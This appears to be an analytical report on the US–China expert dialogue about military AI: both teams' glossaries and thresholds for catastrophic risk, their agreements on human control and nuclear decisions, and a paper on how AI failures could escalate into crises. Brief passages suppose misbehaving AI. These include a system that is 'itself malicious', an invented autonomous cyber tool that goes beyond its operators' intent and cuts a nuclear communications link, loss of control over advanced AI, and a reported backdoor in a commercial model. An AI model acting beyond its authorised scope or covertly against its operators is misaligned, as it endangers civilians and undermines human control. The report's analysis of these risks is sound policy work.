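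Under this definition, a deliberate attack can cause unintentional escalation. For example, American forces might destroy a radar that they believe guides anti-aircraft missiles, but that China also relies on for warning of a nuclear attack. Beijing may then see the strike as crossing a nuclear threshold that Washington did not recognize.

A Chinese officer might not think of that explanation. Most Chinese military writing on crises predates AI, and according to Lawfare it holds that China can control escalation and even benefit from it. An officer with that training might assume the Americans were also controlling their escalation, and answer the strike on the radar with a measured step of his own. The Americans would then see retaliation for something they regarded as a mistake. Some Chinese defence scholars now disagree with the older theory. They think AI will make nuclear clashes more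 likely and conventional wars more likely to get out of control, although their articles are not official guidance for the PLA.

### How bad a catastrophe has to be

The US team set numerical thresholds for only two of its terms, catastrophic risk and existential risk. A catastrophic risk is the risk of an event that would permanently harm at least 20 per cent of a nation's population, or make at least half of its infrastructure or livable environment unusable. The definition of existential risk uses the same proportions for the whole world. In both cases the damage to infrastructure or the environment must be immediate but need not be permanent.

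In round numbers, the population thresholds are these:

| | Population | 20 per cent |
|---|---|---|
| United States | 340 million | 68 million |
| China | 1.4 billion | 280 million |
| World | 8.3 billion | 1.66 billion |

Sixty-eight million people is about eight times the population of New York City, so a nuclear weapon that killed everyone in the city would fall far below the American threshold under this definition. Because the threshold is a proportion of the population, an event that permanently harmed 200 million Chinese people would not count as catastrophic for China, although that is nearly three times the American threshold.

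Most of the worst disasters of the past century or so also fall short if one counts only deaths:

| Disaster | Approximate deaths | Share of the population |
|---|---|---|
| COVID-19 in the United States | 1.2 million | 0.4% |
| Influenza of 1918, worldwide | 50 million | 3% |
| Second World War, worldwide | 75 million | 3% |
| Chinese famine of 1959–61 | 30 million | 5% |
| Second World War, Soviet Union | 27 million | 14% |

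Some of these estimates vary widely, especially those for the famine and the influenza. The death tolls are also only a minimum count of the people harmed, because the definition covers anyone permanently harmed. The team did not explain whether that includes lasting illness, injury or poverty, and a broad reading would bring several of these disasters closer to the threshold. The Soviet Union also lost much of its infrastructure, so the war might qualify there on the second test.

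That second test is much easier to meet because it sets no minimum duration. In April 2025, a blackout cut power to most of Spain and Portugal for much of a day. If infrastructure without electricity counts as unusable, the blackout was arguably a catastrophe under the American definition, while the COVID-19 pandemic was not. The team presumably did not intend this, and a minimum duration of a few months would fix it.

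The existential threshold produces an even odder result. China and the United States together have about 1.74 billion people, or 21 per cent of the world's population. A war that permanently harmed nine-tenths of them, and nobody elsewhere, would affect about 1.57 billion people and so miss the population threshold. Such a war would probably also harm many people in other countries, and it might meet the infrastructure test. Yet the American threshold is low by the standard of philosophers, who usually reserve "existential" for human extinction or a collapse from which humanity never recovers.

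The proportions are older than modern AI. The team's footnotes cite *How Much Is Enough?*, a book about American defence planning in the 1960s by Alain Enthoven and Wayne Smith, who had both worked at the Pentagon. Planners then used similar figures, a fifth to a quarter of the Soviet population and half of Soviet industry, to judge how much destruction the United States had to be able to threaten to deter an attack. The figures were meant to guide how many nuclear weapons to buy, not to mark the point at which governments should start worrying about an accident.

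Other Americans use the word more loosely. CNAS (2024) includes financial meltdowns among possible AI catastrophes, along with biological attacks and nuclear escalation. A market crash that left people alive and power stations running would not meet the US team's definition. If the two governments promised to warn each other only of catastrophic risks as the US team defines them, neither would have to mention an AI-designed virus that it expected to kill 20 million Americans.

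### How useful the definitions are

Dong Ting, who joined the dialogue through the terminology group in 2023, told the webinar that the aim was to understand why the two sides define terms differently, as well as to look for agreement. She said that when the experts discussed meaningful human control, for example, they were mapping how different technological traditions, security cultures and views of risk shape each side's understanding of AI.

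The published lists only partly do this. They show clearly that the definitions differ, but leave readers to work out most of the reasons. Each team's sources partly explain the differences. The Americans rely heavily on Pentagon documents, which mostly explain how to use a term. The Chinese team uses technical standards, military reference works and diplomatic papers, and some of its entries also argue for a policy. Its definition of transparency, for instance, adds that openness must not harm national interests, which matters to anyone seeking a transparency commitment from Beijing.

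In a September 2025 essay, Dong argued that uncertainty about AI has turned the assessment of its risks into "strategic gamesmanship". In her view, American talk of existential risk from the most advanced models makes American technology companies look like both the source of the danger and essential partners in controlling it. She considered Europe's emphasis on ethics strategic too, along with China's description of AI safety as a global public good. When the two teams choose which risks to define, they therefore also influence which risks their countries will worry about, and both teams have an interest in the outcome.

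Neither glossary is official or binding. The US team states that none of its definitions is authoritative and that official policy will supersede them, and the Chinese team called its first list "interim findings". Definitions quoted from government documents carry only the authority of those documents.

Those documents also go out of date. The US team took some definitions from a January 2013 targeting manual, which the Pentagon replaced in 2018. It took its definition of transparency from a 2022 draft of a federal guide to AI risk, although the final version came out in January 2023. The wording may not have changed much, but a Chinese analyst who wants current American doctrine should check the latest versions of the documents themselves.

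The glossaries are probably most useful to the people who prepare and interpret official talks. An interpreter who has read both will know that "cluster" may mean servers and that "loss of control" may mean an ordinary malfunction, and can ask before translating. Forrest has claimed that the glossary also led to the two presidents' statement on nuclear weapons. But neither list has an entry for a nuclear launch decision, and the Chinese test for human control would not settle how much a president could rely on an AI system's advice before ordering a launch.

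## What the two teams agree on and where they differ

The two teams agree that the use of AI-enabled weapons should comply with the laws of war, that people should oversee or control these weapons, and that a human should make the final decision to use nuclear weapons. They have not published detailed rules for applying any of these principles. They differ over the prospects for artificial general intelligence (AGI), how much each country discloses about its military AI, and why the two countries distrust each other.

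The agreements are between experts and do not commit either government. Much of the recent Chinese thinking comes from the June 2026 collection in which Xiao and colleagues drew on the dialogue's discussions. Its five essays are all by Chinese participants and give their own views, not the two teams' joint conclusions.

### The proposals of 2020

In October 2020, CISS reported that members of both teams agreed on following international law and on having humans supervise AI-enabled weapons. Fu and Allen gave a fuller account in essays published that December. Allen wrote that both teams had affirmed that AI-enabled weapons should comply with international law and operate under "appropriate human oversight or control", and that the two sides should keep talking. Both teams also wanted more testing and more research on explainable AI (systems whose reasoning people can follow), because machine-learning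 systems often fail in unexpected ways.

Fu reported a joint call for military restraint. She then wrote that countries should ban decision-support systems that are "not cognizant of responsibility or risk", though it is unclear whether she was still describing an agreement. Fu later wrote in *Intelligence, Humanity, and Major-Power Responsibility* that AI currently has no moral capacity. Read literally, the ban she proposed in 2020 would therefore cover every AI system that advises a commander.

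| Proposal in 2020 | Who supported it |
|---|---|
| Follow international law, especially distinction and proportionality | Both teams |
| Keep appropriate human oversight or control | Both teams |
| Do more testing and more research on explainable AI | Both teams |
| Show restraint in military uses of AI | Both teams |
| Set a minimum level of human involvement | Apparently the Chinese team |
| Grade weapons on five levels of autonomy | Chinese team |
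| Apply a "traffic light" rule to targets | Chinese experts |
| Create an international committee on AI governance | Fu |

The five levels ran from "semi-automated" to "fully automated". Such a scale would give negotiators options between a total ban and no limit. But a single grade can hide the most important feature, which is whether a person must approve each target. A sophisticated drone might fly a whole mission by itself and still need that approval, while a simple landmine can kill without it. China's 2022 paper for the UN talks instead sorted weapons into "acceptable" and "unacceptable".

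According to CISS, the traffic-light rule would allow AI-enabled weapons to attack only military targets that they had fully identified. This would rule out an attack if any doubt remained, a standard that human soldiers often cannot meet.

Fu's committee was to bring together researchers, officials and policy experts. She modeled it on the Pugwash Conferences, where scientists from both sides of the Cold War discussed nuclear arms control. Zheng reported at the time, in *China-US relations*, that she told a Tsinghua forum the need was urgent.

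Neither essay attributes a specific rule to the American team. Allen raised possible limits on targets and training data as questions, and his list of agreements includes no answers to them. In her later essay, Fu said the project was working on a norm against using AI weapons on civilian infrastructure such as nuclear power plants and large dams. The United States might find this norm harder to accept than China would, because China has joined a 1977 treaty that already gives such sites special protection in war and the United States has not.

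### The laws of war

In their April 2024 article for Brookings, Hass and Kahl repeated the agreements on law and human oversight almost word for word and added the one on nuclear weapons. More than three years of further discussion had not made the first two more specific, at least in public.

Distinction means that armed forces may attack only fighters and military objects, not civilians or their property. Proportionality forbids an attack if the expected harm to civilians would be excessive compared with the military advantage. Both rules already bind the United States and China, so the teams were agreeing that a new kind of weapon is not exempt. That agreement was worth reaching, but it does not specify how reliable the weapon has to be.

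An American and a Chinese expert could both endorse distinction, the rule that attackers must distinguish military targets from civilians, and still disagree about whether to field a particular weapon. Suppose a weapon searches an area containing 1,000 civilian trucks and 10 missile launchers, and identifies each vehicle correctly 99 per cent of the time. It would find about 10 launchers and mistake about 10 trucks for launchers, so about half of its strikes would hit civilians. Commanders must take every feasible precaution to avoid this, but the law sets no maximum error rate.

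The teams also used "proportionality" in a second sense. Fu wrote that a state defending itself must match the scale of its force to the seriousness of the attack. Allen seems to have meant something similar when he asked how proportionality could prevent escalation. Li Bin, who then led the Chinese team, covered both senses when he presented the team's research in December 2020.

The two meanings of proportionality can give different answers. If one country's drone sinks a patrol boat and the other country destroys a naval base in reply without hurting any civilians, the reply might pass the test that protects civilians and still be far out of proportion to the original attack. It is unclear from the 2024 wording which meaning the teams intended. Proportion to the original attack is probably more important for preventing a war between the United States and China.

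### Human oversight

The two hosts described their agreement on human oversight differently from the start. Allen used the word "appropriate", while CISS reported after the third round that there should "always" be human supervision throughout an AI system's decision-making. In the later glossaries, the Chinese team's definition of meaningful human control was also stricter.

The phrase "oversight or control" also helps people with different views agree, because oversight could mean watching a system and stepping in when something goes wrong, while control could mean approving each strike.

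Even a rule that a person must approve every strike may achieve little. Sun Chenghao warned in his response to Sisson that the human role in many systems amounts to formal approval, with little chance to intervene. An officer who has four seconds to check each target is technically in control, but will probably approve whatever the machine recommends. The teams would need to agree on how much time and information the officer must have, but they have published no standard for either. The subject was still open in 2026, when Brookings' *Advancing human control of military AI* set out one American and one Chinese view of what the two countries could do.

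### Nuclear weapons

The nuclear agreement is the clearest of the three. It rules out a system that launches nuclear weapons without a human decision, and it makes people responsible for that decision. But it applies only to the "final decision", and AI could influence almost every step before it.

A president might have ten minutes to respond to a warning of incoming missiles. If AI systems had detected the launch, predicted the targets and ranked the possible responses, the president would still make the final decision, but almost all the information would have come from machines. Qi Haotian of Peking University made a similar point in the 2026 collection. He thought that because AI would be built into many parts of a large system of people and machines, who controls "the button" was no longer the hardest problem.

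Sun thought a complete ban on AI in nuclear command and communications was unrealistic, and that the two countries should also consider AI's benefits. He proposed breaking the use of nuclear weapons into separate steps and identifying the risks at each. This would be a useful next task for the teams, since a false sensor reading and a bad recommendation to a president need different safeguards.

The agreement also does not cover the aircraft and missiles that carry nuclear weapons. In a December 2021 report for CISS that drew on the first five rounds, Zhu Rongsheng complained that American officials promised human control over nuclear launches while the Air Force added AI to aircraft such as the B-2 bomber, which can carry nuclear bombs. The two policies are compatible, because an AI system that helps a crew find a target does not decide to drop a nuclear bomb. But an adversary who sees the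 bomber approaching cannot tell whether it is carrying nuclear weapons.

Qi worried that better AI-enabled reconnaissance would let one country find the other's nuclear forces. If a country has 100 mobile launchers and its rival can find and destroy half of them, 50 survive, which is plenty for retaliation. If AI raises the rival's success rate to 95 per cent, only five survive, and the country may feel that it has to use its weapons early or lose them. The teams' agreement does not address this danger, because a person would make the decision in either case.

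Qi proposed that the two countries promise not to use nuclear weapons first. China has long had such a policy, but the United States has always refused to adopt one, partly because its allies rely on the American nuclear threat to deter conventional attacks. Although the teams could agree on who should make a nuclear decision, their governments would find it much harder to agree on when nuclear use should be allowed.

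### Artificial general intelligence

At the January 2025 Brookings webinar, Hass said that the Chinese participants had seemed more sceptical than the Americans about when, or whether, AGI would arrive. He asked Jacquelyn Schneider why it mattered. She said the main worry was that governments would let such a system decide whether to start a war or escalate one, possibly to nuclear war.

Dong Ting of CISS offered several explanations for the gap, one of them philosophical. In her view, Chinese thinkers see intelligence as something people build up through experience and never complete, while the Western tradition also recognises knowledge that goes beyond experience, which makes a finished AGI easier to imagine. This explanation is not very convincing, because Western philosophy also has a strong empiricist tradition, and the leading American systems learn by accumulating patterns from enormous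 amounts of data, which is close to what she described as the Chinese view.

Her practical explanations were better. Chinese start-ups have less access to patient investors, so they need products that make money quickly, while American companies can afford longer and more speculative research. She also said many Chinese experts expected major breakthroughs within about five years. They mainly doubted that large language models were the only way to reach AGI.

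Lu Chuanying, speaking only for himself, went further and said that the current approach of using ever more data and larger models would not produce AGI. The systems he had been using were good at generating text and images, and he saw no path from there to general intelligence. AI agents now carry out long technical tasks on their own, so that evidence is out of date. Lu acknowledged that he could be wrong about the distant future, since people tend to overestimate what a technology will do soon and underestimate what it will do later.

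Schneider replied that AGI is a spectrum and that arguing about whether a system has reached it is somewhat academic. She thought it more important to know when leaders would believe a system was good enough to trust with strategic decisions. This is the most useful point in the exchange because it applies no matter who is right about the technology. A government that overestimates its AI could hand it a decision too early, and a rival that expects this might panic.

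By June 2026 Lu had turned to a different question, how the two countries organise themselves to pursue AGI. In his essay for the CISS collection, he treated the dispute over whether large models can lead to AGI as unresolved. He described the American approach as "model-centric", with a few large companies pushing for breakthroughs in the most advanced systems. He wrote that China spreads AI through industry and public services, and builds the computing networks and data systems this requires. He noted that Chinese strategy documents do not use the term AGI.

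Lu saw advantages and risks in both approaches and thought neither was simply better. In his view, the American one produces breakthroughs faster but could leave the country stuck with one technical method, while the Chinese one is more stable but hard to coordinate and less predictable in its results. His account of the history is less reliable. He dated systematic American preparation for AGI to a 2016 Obama administration report, but that report advised that long-term concerns about general AI should have little effect on current policy.

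Three months later, Xiao (2026) wrote in *Beijing and Washington Can Build AI Safety Despite Mutual Distrust* that views in the two countries' laboratories were converging. Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind had called in July for urgent action on the risks of approaching AGI. Xiao saw a similar consensus emerging in China, where Liang Wenfeng of DeepSeek and Tang Jie of Z.ai had recently discussed AGI in public and stressed safety evaluation and responsible deployment.

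The gap Hass described in 2025 has therefore probably narrowed, at least among the people who build AI systems. But company leaders have commercial reasons to talk about AGI, and neither Liang nor Tang speaks for the Chinese government or the experts in the dialogue.

### Openness about military AI

A journalist asked the January 2025 panel how the two countries' approaches to military AI compared. Schneider said there was "a bit of an asymmetry" because the United States had published and publicly discussed its policies, while the American team was still waiting for China to do the same. None of the Chinese panelists answered her.

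If she meant that China had published nothing, she was wrong. China presented its first position paper on regulating military AI at a UN conference on 13 December 2021, according to CNA's *The China AI and Autonomy Report* (2021). Zhu Rongsheng's report for CISS, dated the next day, lists that paper among documents the two governments could discuss, alongside the Pentagon's ethical principles and its guidelines for responsible AI.

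Her claim is better supported if she meant rules that a country sets for its own armed forces. Qi's 2026 essay unintentionally supports it. To show that the United States restrains itself, he cited the Pentagon's directive on autonomous weapons, which requires senior officials to review certain weapons before development and again before deployment. His Chinese examples were diplomatic documents urging all countries, especially the major powers, to act prudently and keep military AI under human control. He wanted to show that both countries had taken steps to limit the riskiest uses, so he had good reason to cite a Chinese equivalent of the directive if one was public.

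Schneider's point therefore still largely held in the summer of 2026. China's military programmes remained extremely secret, according to a Bloomberg story that the Ukrainian site InternetUA summarised that August. Articles in *China Military Science*, a leading PLA journal, gave a rare view of them. In one, a major general who runs a PLA engineering university proposed automating decisions in real time with AI. In another, researchers from that university and NUDT wanted commanders and machines to make decisions together.

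Neither article is official policy, and the two proposals could lead to very different weapons. In *China's Military Says AI Can't Replace Commanders. Xi Is Testing That*, Lim (2026) reports that the PLA's newspaper has insisted for years that AI cannot replace commanders, but doubts that the military can keep this promise. *Prospects Have Dimmed for Autonomous Weapons Guardrails*, published by the Canadian think tank CIGI, describes China's position on autonomous weapons as strategically ambiguous.

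China has understandable reasons for saying little. A country that believes it is behind may not want to reveal its weaknesses, and Kahl acknowledged that both sides could worry about espionage. Sun wrote that nuclear and other strategic capabilities were too sensitive for mutual transparency any time soon. Qi was a little more optimistic and suggested that the two countries might one day share limited information about how they test military AI.

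American openness has not earned as much trust as Schneider might have hoped. Zhu Rongsheng based his complaint about the B-2 on press reports and American officials' public statements, so the information that was supposed to reassure China also helped him argue that Washington was hiding something. An American critic would struggle to compare Chinese policy and practice in the same way, because so little of either is public.

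### Why the two countries distrust each other

Xiao has put much of the blame on American policy. In her November 2025 reply to Sisson, she wrote that Washington had tightened export controls, screened more foreign investment and blacklisted Chinese companies to win an AI race. She argued that China saw these measures as attempts to contain its development and preserve American dominance. In the June 2026 collection, she added that if governments treat every advance in AI as one side's loss, they will find it politically difficult to cooperate on safety.

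Zhu Rongsheng had made a more specific complaint in 2021. He wrote that American agencies had banned drones made by the Chinese company DJI on security grounds, and that the Pentagon then reported in June that the models it had tested contained no malicious code. He saw this as an example of American policy driven by fear. But in July the Pentagon said that the report's release had been unauthorised and that it still regarded DJI's drones as a potential threat.

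The American participants have talked more about what they do not know. For example, Schneider complained about unpublished policies, and Chris Meserole feared two military build-ups with little communication. In 2024 Hass and Kahl also worried that deepfakes (realistic synthetic videos) could be used to interfere in elections, and asked how the two governments could find out who had made them and why.

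Washington's main reason for restricting advanced chips is that the PLA could use them. This concern has some basis, since at least seven university laboratories that support the Chinese military have been trying to obtain advanced Nvidia chips, according to the Bloomberg story. Xiao did not discuss such cases in her 2025 and 2026 essays. The controls also hurt Chinese companies with no military purpose, so a Chinese expert can reasonably see them as an attempt to hold back the whole country.

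Fu's later essay was harsher than Xiao's. She wrote that the American administration had shown little willingness to work with China on international AI governance. That is hard to accept as a general description, because the two governments held official talks on AI in May 2024 and agreed in May 2026 to hold more.

By September 2026 Xiao was criticising both governments. She wrote that Washington wanted to discuss shared risks while treating Chinese AI as a strategic threat, and that Beijing wanted serious technical talks but had not publicly stated its goals for them. She also described suspicion spreading in both directions. American officials had discussed sanctions on Chinese AI companies after a dispute over whether they had copied abilities from American models. After a Chinese government database carried a report of a "backdoor" in Anthropic's Claude, the Chinese company Alibaba banned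 its employees from using Claude.

Xiao in 2025, like Allen in 2020, explained the problem as a security dilemma. Qi thought it was worse than that, because each country also hopes to use AI to shift the balance in its own favour. Better information about each other's intentions could do a lot of good if Xiao is right, but might confirm some of the fears if Qi is. Qi wrote that recognising common risks would not be enough to break the cycle of suspicion.

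Each team also wants something the other cannot provide. The Americans would like to see the PLA's rules for using AI, which the Chinese experts cannot publish. Xiao would like Washington to avoid new sanctions just before official talks, but nobody on the American team can stop them.

### How soon to discuss military AI

In 2024, Hass and Kahl urged the two governments to discuss military AI directly, including ways to prevent unintended escalation. Two years later, Sun was more cautious. He thought the governments should build on principles they had already accepted, such as human control of nuclear weapons, and not rush into detailed military talks. He saw more room for cooperation on hallucinations (false statements that AI models present as fact), terrorist misuse, unemployment and climate forecasting.

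Qi went further than Sun, arguing that military AI should be a core subject of the two countries' security talks, on a par with nuclear weapons. He reasoned that the danger grows as AI moves up the chain of command. A mistake in one drone may do limited damage, but a system that combines intelligence from a whole region and recommends strikes could draw commanders into a larger conflict before they understand what has happened.

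He also proposed a deliberately limited emergency channel. Officials would use it to establish whether an AI-related incident was real, whether someone had faked it and whether it was spreading, and would leave blame for later. They would exchange a short list of facts, including when the incident happened, what it affected and how confident they were about its source. This is more practical than asking two governments to resolve a crisis by phone, though neither may know enough in the first few hours to provide these facts.

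Dong applied similar reasoning to disinformation, which she said had rarely come up in US–China discussions of AI except as an accusation. Her claim seems too strong for this dialogue, which held a session on the subject in Venice in 2024. Hass and Kahl had asked in April 2024 what limits governments should accept on their own use of AI in information operations. Dong set aside who was responsible, because a fake video could cause a crisis whatever its maker intended. She proposed that the two governments consult for a few hours before reacting publicly.

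She also wanted them to make labels on AI-generated content readable in both countries, and to put more official documents online so that chatbots would draw on reliable sources about US–China relations. The first idea should be fairly uncontroversial. Americans would probably resist the second, because a Chinese government document about Taiwan may be an authentic record of Beijing's position but a poor source for a chatbot's answer.

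## The two teams' paper on military crises caused by AI

*Steps toward AI governance in the military domain*, published in late 2025, describes how an AI failure could grow into a military crisis and what the two governments might do about it. It consists of an essay by Melanie Sisson of Brookings and replies by Colin Kahl, Sun Chenghao and Xiao Qian. All four are members of the two teams, and each gives only their own views.

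CISS posted Xiao's reply to Sisson on 18 November 2025, two days after the Dubai round ended. Xiao mentions an American AI plan released that July, so she finished the reply between July and November. Brookings may have put the whole paper online a little earlier. Some of the vocabulary is older, as both teams' glossaries had included the term "out of control AI-powered military crisis" since March.

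### How a crisis develops

Sisson is mainly concerned with the harm that military AI could do to civilians. She says governments should work on both what she calls governance, which makes a crisis less likely, for example by prohibiting some uses of AI, and preparedness, which limits the damage if a crisis happens anyway.

She describes a crisis as an interaction between states that goes through four phases:

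- Initiation, when an AI system fails, or when a government uses one in a dangerous or provocative way, knowingly or not.
- Action, meaning what the system then does. Other states can observe this, but not necessarily its cause.
- Effect, which can be harm to civilians, infrastructure, armed forces or the natural environment.
- Response, when the harmed country tries to contain the damage, confronts the military it blames, or retaliates.

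Her list of causes begins with three kinds of technical failure. An AI model can make an error that engineers can identify, or one they can't, because nobody can follow the model's reasoning or because the system itself is malicious. A natural event, such as a solar storm, can also distort the signals the model receives.

The other causes are government actions. A government can disrupt a system, for instance by corrupting its data or flooding it with false signals, or destroy it with a cyberattack or physical force. Either act can be intentional, or it can be accidental or unauthorised, which makes four kinds of action.

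These categories overlap, because an AI model's error may cause a government to disrupt something by accident. They also leave out non-state groups. If terrorists fed false tracks into a country's radar network, the cause would be neither a technical failure nor a government's decision. Sun suggested sorting risks by who or what starts them, with non-state groups as a separate class, which would fill this gap.

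### An invented example

Suppose an American survey ship is mapping the seabed off the Chinese coast in thick fog. A Chinese surveillance system trained on few examples of such ships misidentifies it as a destroyer preparing to fire missiles. This error begins the initiation phase of the crisis. It is the most ordinary kind of failure on Sisson's list because engineers could later work out what went wrong.

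The action occurs when the surveillance system passes its warning to a defensive system, which automatically jams the ship's radar and navigation. The Americans know that China has jammed an unarmed ship but don't know about the misreading.

The effect is that the ship can no longer navigate in the fog and hits a fishing boat, and nine people drown. In response, Washington sends a warship to the area and orders a cyberattack on the jammer, using an AI tool that moves through Chinese networks on its own.

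The American response starts a second cycle. The tool disables the jammer, but it also accidentally cuts a communications link on the same network. The Chinese navy uses that link to reach its nuclear-armed submarines. Naval headquarters loses contact with the submarines, and China's leaders see an attack on their nuclear forces and put their land-based missiles on alert. American satellites may detect the missiles moving, and a third cycle could follow.

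The two cycles need different remedies. Better training data might have prevented the first, but it would not have stopped a cyber tool from going further than its operators intended. A phone call after the jamming might have prevented the second, if the Americans had believed what they heard. The model is useful mainly because it helps people find points where a measure could interrupt a crisis.

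The paper is less helpful for understanding why a government chooses one response over another. For example, a president might accept an apology for the jamming a month after a friendly summit but reject the same apology during a trade war.

### Deciding what to deal with first

Sisson thinks that how the two countries cooperate will depend on whether they can first agree on a way to rank the dangers, and she suggests three. They could rank them by risk, which is the probability of an event multiplied by its seriousness. They could count the foreseeable scenarios in which each type of system might cause a crisis. Or they could begin with the technology closest to military use.

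The methods can give very different answers. The figures below are all invented, with seriousness on a scale from 1 to 10.

| Danger | Foreseeable scenarios | Years until use | Seriousness | Probability | Risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Surveillance error | 12 | 0 | 2 | 0.10 | 0.20 |
| Drone swarm out of control | 5 | 3 | 5 | 0.05 | 0.25 |
| AI error in nuclear command | 2 | 8 | 10 | 0.03 | 0.30 |

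By risk, nuclear command comes first, the drone swarm second and surveillance last. The other two methods exactly reverse this order.

The ranking by risk is also sensitive to small changes in the estimated probabilities. If the probability of a nuclear command error is 0.01 instead of 0.03, its risk falls to 0.10 and it drops from first place to last. It ranks first only if the probability is above 0.025. Nobody can reliably tell a 3 per cent chance from a 1 per cent chance of something that has never happened, and Sisson acknowledges that there is no widely accepted way to estimate such probabilities.

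The scores for seriousness matter just as much. A nuclear war would be far more than five times as bad as a typical surveillance error. If nuclear war scored 1,000 instead of 10, the risk from nuclear command would be 10 even at the lower probability, which is 40 times the risk from the drone swarm.

Counting scenarios avoids guessing at probabilities, but the count depends on how finely analysts divide them. If they grouped the 12 surveillance scenarios by land, sea and air, they would have only three. A list may also be short because nobody has thought about the danger for long.

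Sisson lets governments combine these methods with predictions of how badly each danger would affect civilians. If they multiplied the number of scenarios by seriousness, surveillance would score 24, the drone swarm 25 and nuclear command 20. The same figures can therefore put any of the three dangers first, depending on the method, and negotiators could choose the method that favors the topic they already wanted to discuss. Her emphasis on civilians also has a drawback, because sinking a warship with 300 sailors would score zero for civilian harm but could still start a war.

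Sun thought nearness to deployment was perhaps the most practical of the three methods, but he worried that it would miss an immature technology that suddenly came into use. He preferred a mixture in which governments would deal with mature systems first and keep watching the others. With the invented figures, they would write rules for surveillance now and move nuclear command up the list if its estimated time to deployment fell from eight years toward three.

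John Allen's argument for agreeing on limits early is a stronger objection to starting with the most immediate systems. If he was right, it may be best to start with the system that is eight years away, and hardest to start with the surveillance system already in service.

Sisson's methods also leave out how likely the two governments are to agree. Perry World House, a research centre at the University of Pennsylvania, is looking for measures that Beijing and different leaders in Washington might accept. Its *Emerging Technology Pathways to Risk Reduction and the Global Nuclear Landscape* (2026) suggests that there might be more potential for agreement on issues involving both AI and nuclear weapons than on other issues in either field. The 2024 statement by Biden and Xi on nuclear weapons fits this view and also suggests that governments can act without a common ranking method, since two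 countries can accept the same measure for different reasons.

### Why AI is hard to verify

Kahl praised the framework, but thought that even if the two countries agreed on priorities, they would struggle to find measures that were technically and politically possible. In his reply to Sisson, he drew on research into past arms control, which suggests that countries find it especially hard to limit a technology when its military and civilian uses look alike.

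AI has what he called a "double-distinguishability problem". Software that could attack a network may be in a civilian company or a military headquarters, so outsiders cannot easily tell what it is for. They also cannot see which military drones and satellites use AI.

American and Soviet negotiators could base limits on missiles partly on what satellites could count. Satellites would be little help in verifying a treaty on AI in drones, because a software update could let a remotely controlled aircraft choose its own targets without changing how it looks. Inspectors could read the drone's code, but the next update could make their findings out of date, and they might have learned how to defeat the drone.

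Nuclear command has the same difficulty. In an interview described in the Strauss Center's *Challenges and Opportunities for AI in Military Systems*, the scholar Sheena Greitens pointed out that any use of AI in nuclear command and control is very hard to verify. She asked Michael Horowitz, a former Pentagon official, how meaningful it was for states to promise to keep people involved in nuclear decisions.

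Kahl therefore looked for "no-regrets" measures, which the two countries could take without first solving this problem. Besides a shared classification of failures and an exchange of testing principles, he suggested that they:

- define together the four kinds of dangerous government use on Sisson's list
- notify each other of peacetime exercises with drone swarms and other AI-enabled systems, and share the safety lessons afterwards
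- set up a standard procedure for communicating when an AI-enabled system has effects that nobody intended
- promise not to fake or manipulate official communications with AI, and agree on ways to check that a voice or text message is genuine
- require a person to authorise any use of weapons when their forces meet in peacetime, for example when one country's ships shadow the other's
- add to the 2024 nuclear statement a promise not to use AI to interfere with each other's nuclear command, control and communications.

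In the invented incident, Beijing could have used the communication procedure to explain the jamming before Washington responded. The promise about nuclear command would have given American planners a reason to keep their cyber tool away from the shared network. But the rule about weapons might not have helped, since it is unclear whether it covers a jammer. The two countries would probably do better to extend it to anything that can blind or disable a ship.

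Kahl also wanted them to cooperate to prevent people from losing control of advanced AI and non-state groups from misusing it. The Cold War gave him hope, because Washington and Moscow had cooperated on the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty and limited their own arsenals. The precedent shows that bitter rivals can reach agreements, but the distinguishability problem he described makes it a poor guide to limits on AI, since missiles are much easier to count than AI systems.

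### Proving that people are in control

Sun wanted Sisson's categories of error to be more detailed. He proposed logging cases where an AI system's decision differs greatly from what people expected, such as a missile defence system failing to recognise an incoming threat. The log would help engineers tell flaws in the model from unexpected outside causes.

He did not say whether the two countries would show each other these logs. They probably would not, because a rival could learn from a complete log exactly when the system fails. Secret logs can still make the world a little safer, since each country would be less likely to start a crisis by mistake.

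Sun also classified systems by the role people play in them. A person either approves each action ("in the loop"), supervises and steps in when necessary ("on the loop"), or plays no part once the system is running ("out of the loop"). He thought that nuclear command and identifying targets for lethal attack should always stay in the first two groups, but that some surveillance and logistics systems could gradually move into the third, because speed is valuable there and they do not directly kill anyone.

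The survey ship is a counterexample. The surveillance system killed nobody directly, but another machine acted on its report before any person had looked at it. A safer rule would let a surveillance system run without supervision only if a person reads its output before anything is done with it.

Sun's most important demand was that a country should be able to demonstrate that its human control is real. His logs could help. Suppose a system recommends 1,000 targets and about 50 are mistakes. The logs would show that an officer who approved all 1,000 was not really checking, while one who rejected 45 of the mistakes clearly was.

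An army could easily use this test on itself. Convincing a rival of the results would be much harder, because the rival could not tell whether the records were genuine.

Many missiles, bombers and satellite links serve both nuclear and conventional missions, and Sun thought that trying to separate them might be impractical or even harmful. He wanted better ways to judge in real time what a system's activation means, including arrangements for both countries to see the same picture of events. Rivals in a crisis would be reluctant to share sensor data, and each would suspect the other of doctoring it, but they might manage to share the track of a single object, such as one ship.

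### Whether trust has to come first

Xiao spent much less time on technical measures. Her reply to Sisson focused on the security dilemma, which Allen had written about in 2020. She credited the idea to the American political scientist John Herz, who proposed it in 1950. She said the dilemma arises partly because no authority above states can protect them.

She saw the same gap in AI, since no binding treaty covers the technology as a whole. She also thought American efforts to build technology alliances that exclude China had not made the world safer. In her view, the two countries need to move beyond the security dilemma before they can build confidence over AI, and rebuilding basic trust is "the only viable path forward".

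This risks putting things in the wrong order, because governments use confidence-building measures when they do not trust each other, and might never begin if they had to wait for trust. But Xiao's proposed first steps are modest enough to mostly avoid this problem. She suggested starting with a technical and academic discussion, such as one about Sisson's ranking of dangers, and cooperating on AI safety principles and best practices, which are less sensitive than weapons. She also wanted both countries to keep official channels open during crises and to help developing countries use AI.

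Xiao thought Sisson had touched on the security dilemma by observing that there was no method for ranking the dangers and no accepted way to estimate their probability. This misreads Sisson, who wrote that there were many possible methods. Xiao also confused two kinds of uncertainty. States in a security dilemma are unsure what their rivals intend, while Sisson was writing about uncertainty over how often machines will fail and crises will follow. The survey ship's crew faced both kinds. More trust could have made Washington slower to blame Beijing, but the surveillance system would still have made the same mistake.

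Sun also believed that technical measures would fail without political trust and legal norms. He proposed advance notice of deployments, reports after operations, and eventually international legal instruments, with the United Nations as one place to develop them. This would require more interest than the United States and China have recently shown. After a summit on responsible military AI in A Coruña, Spain, Horowitz and Kahn wrote in *Military AI adoption is outpacing global cooperation* that both countries appeared increasingly detached from that forum, at least for the moment.

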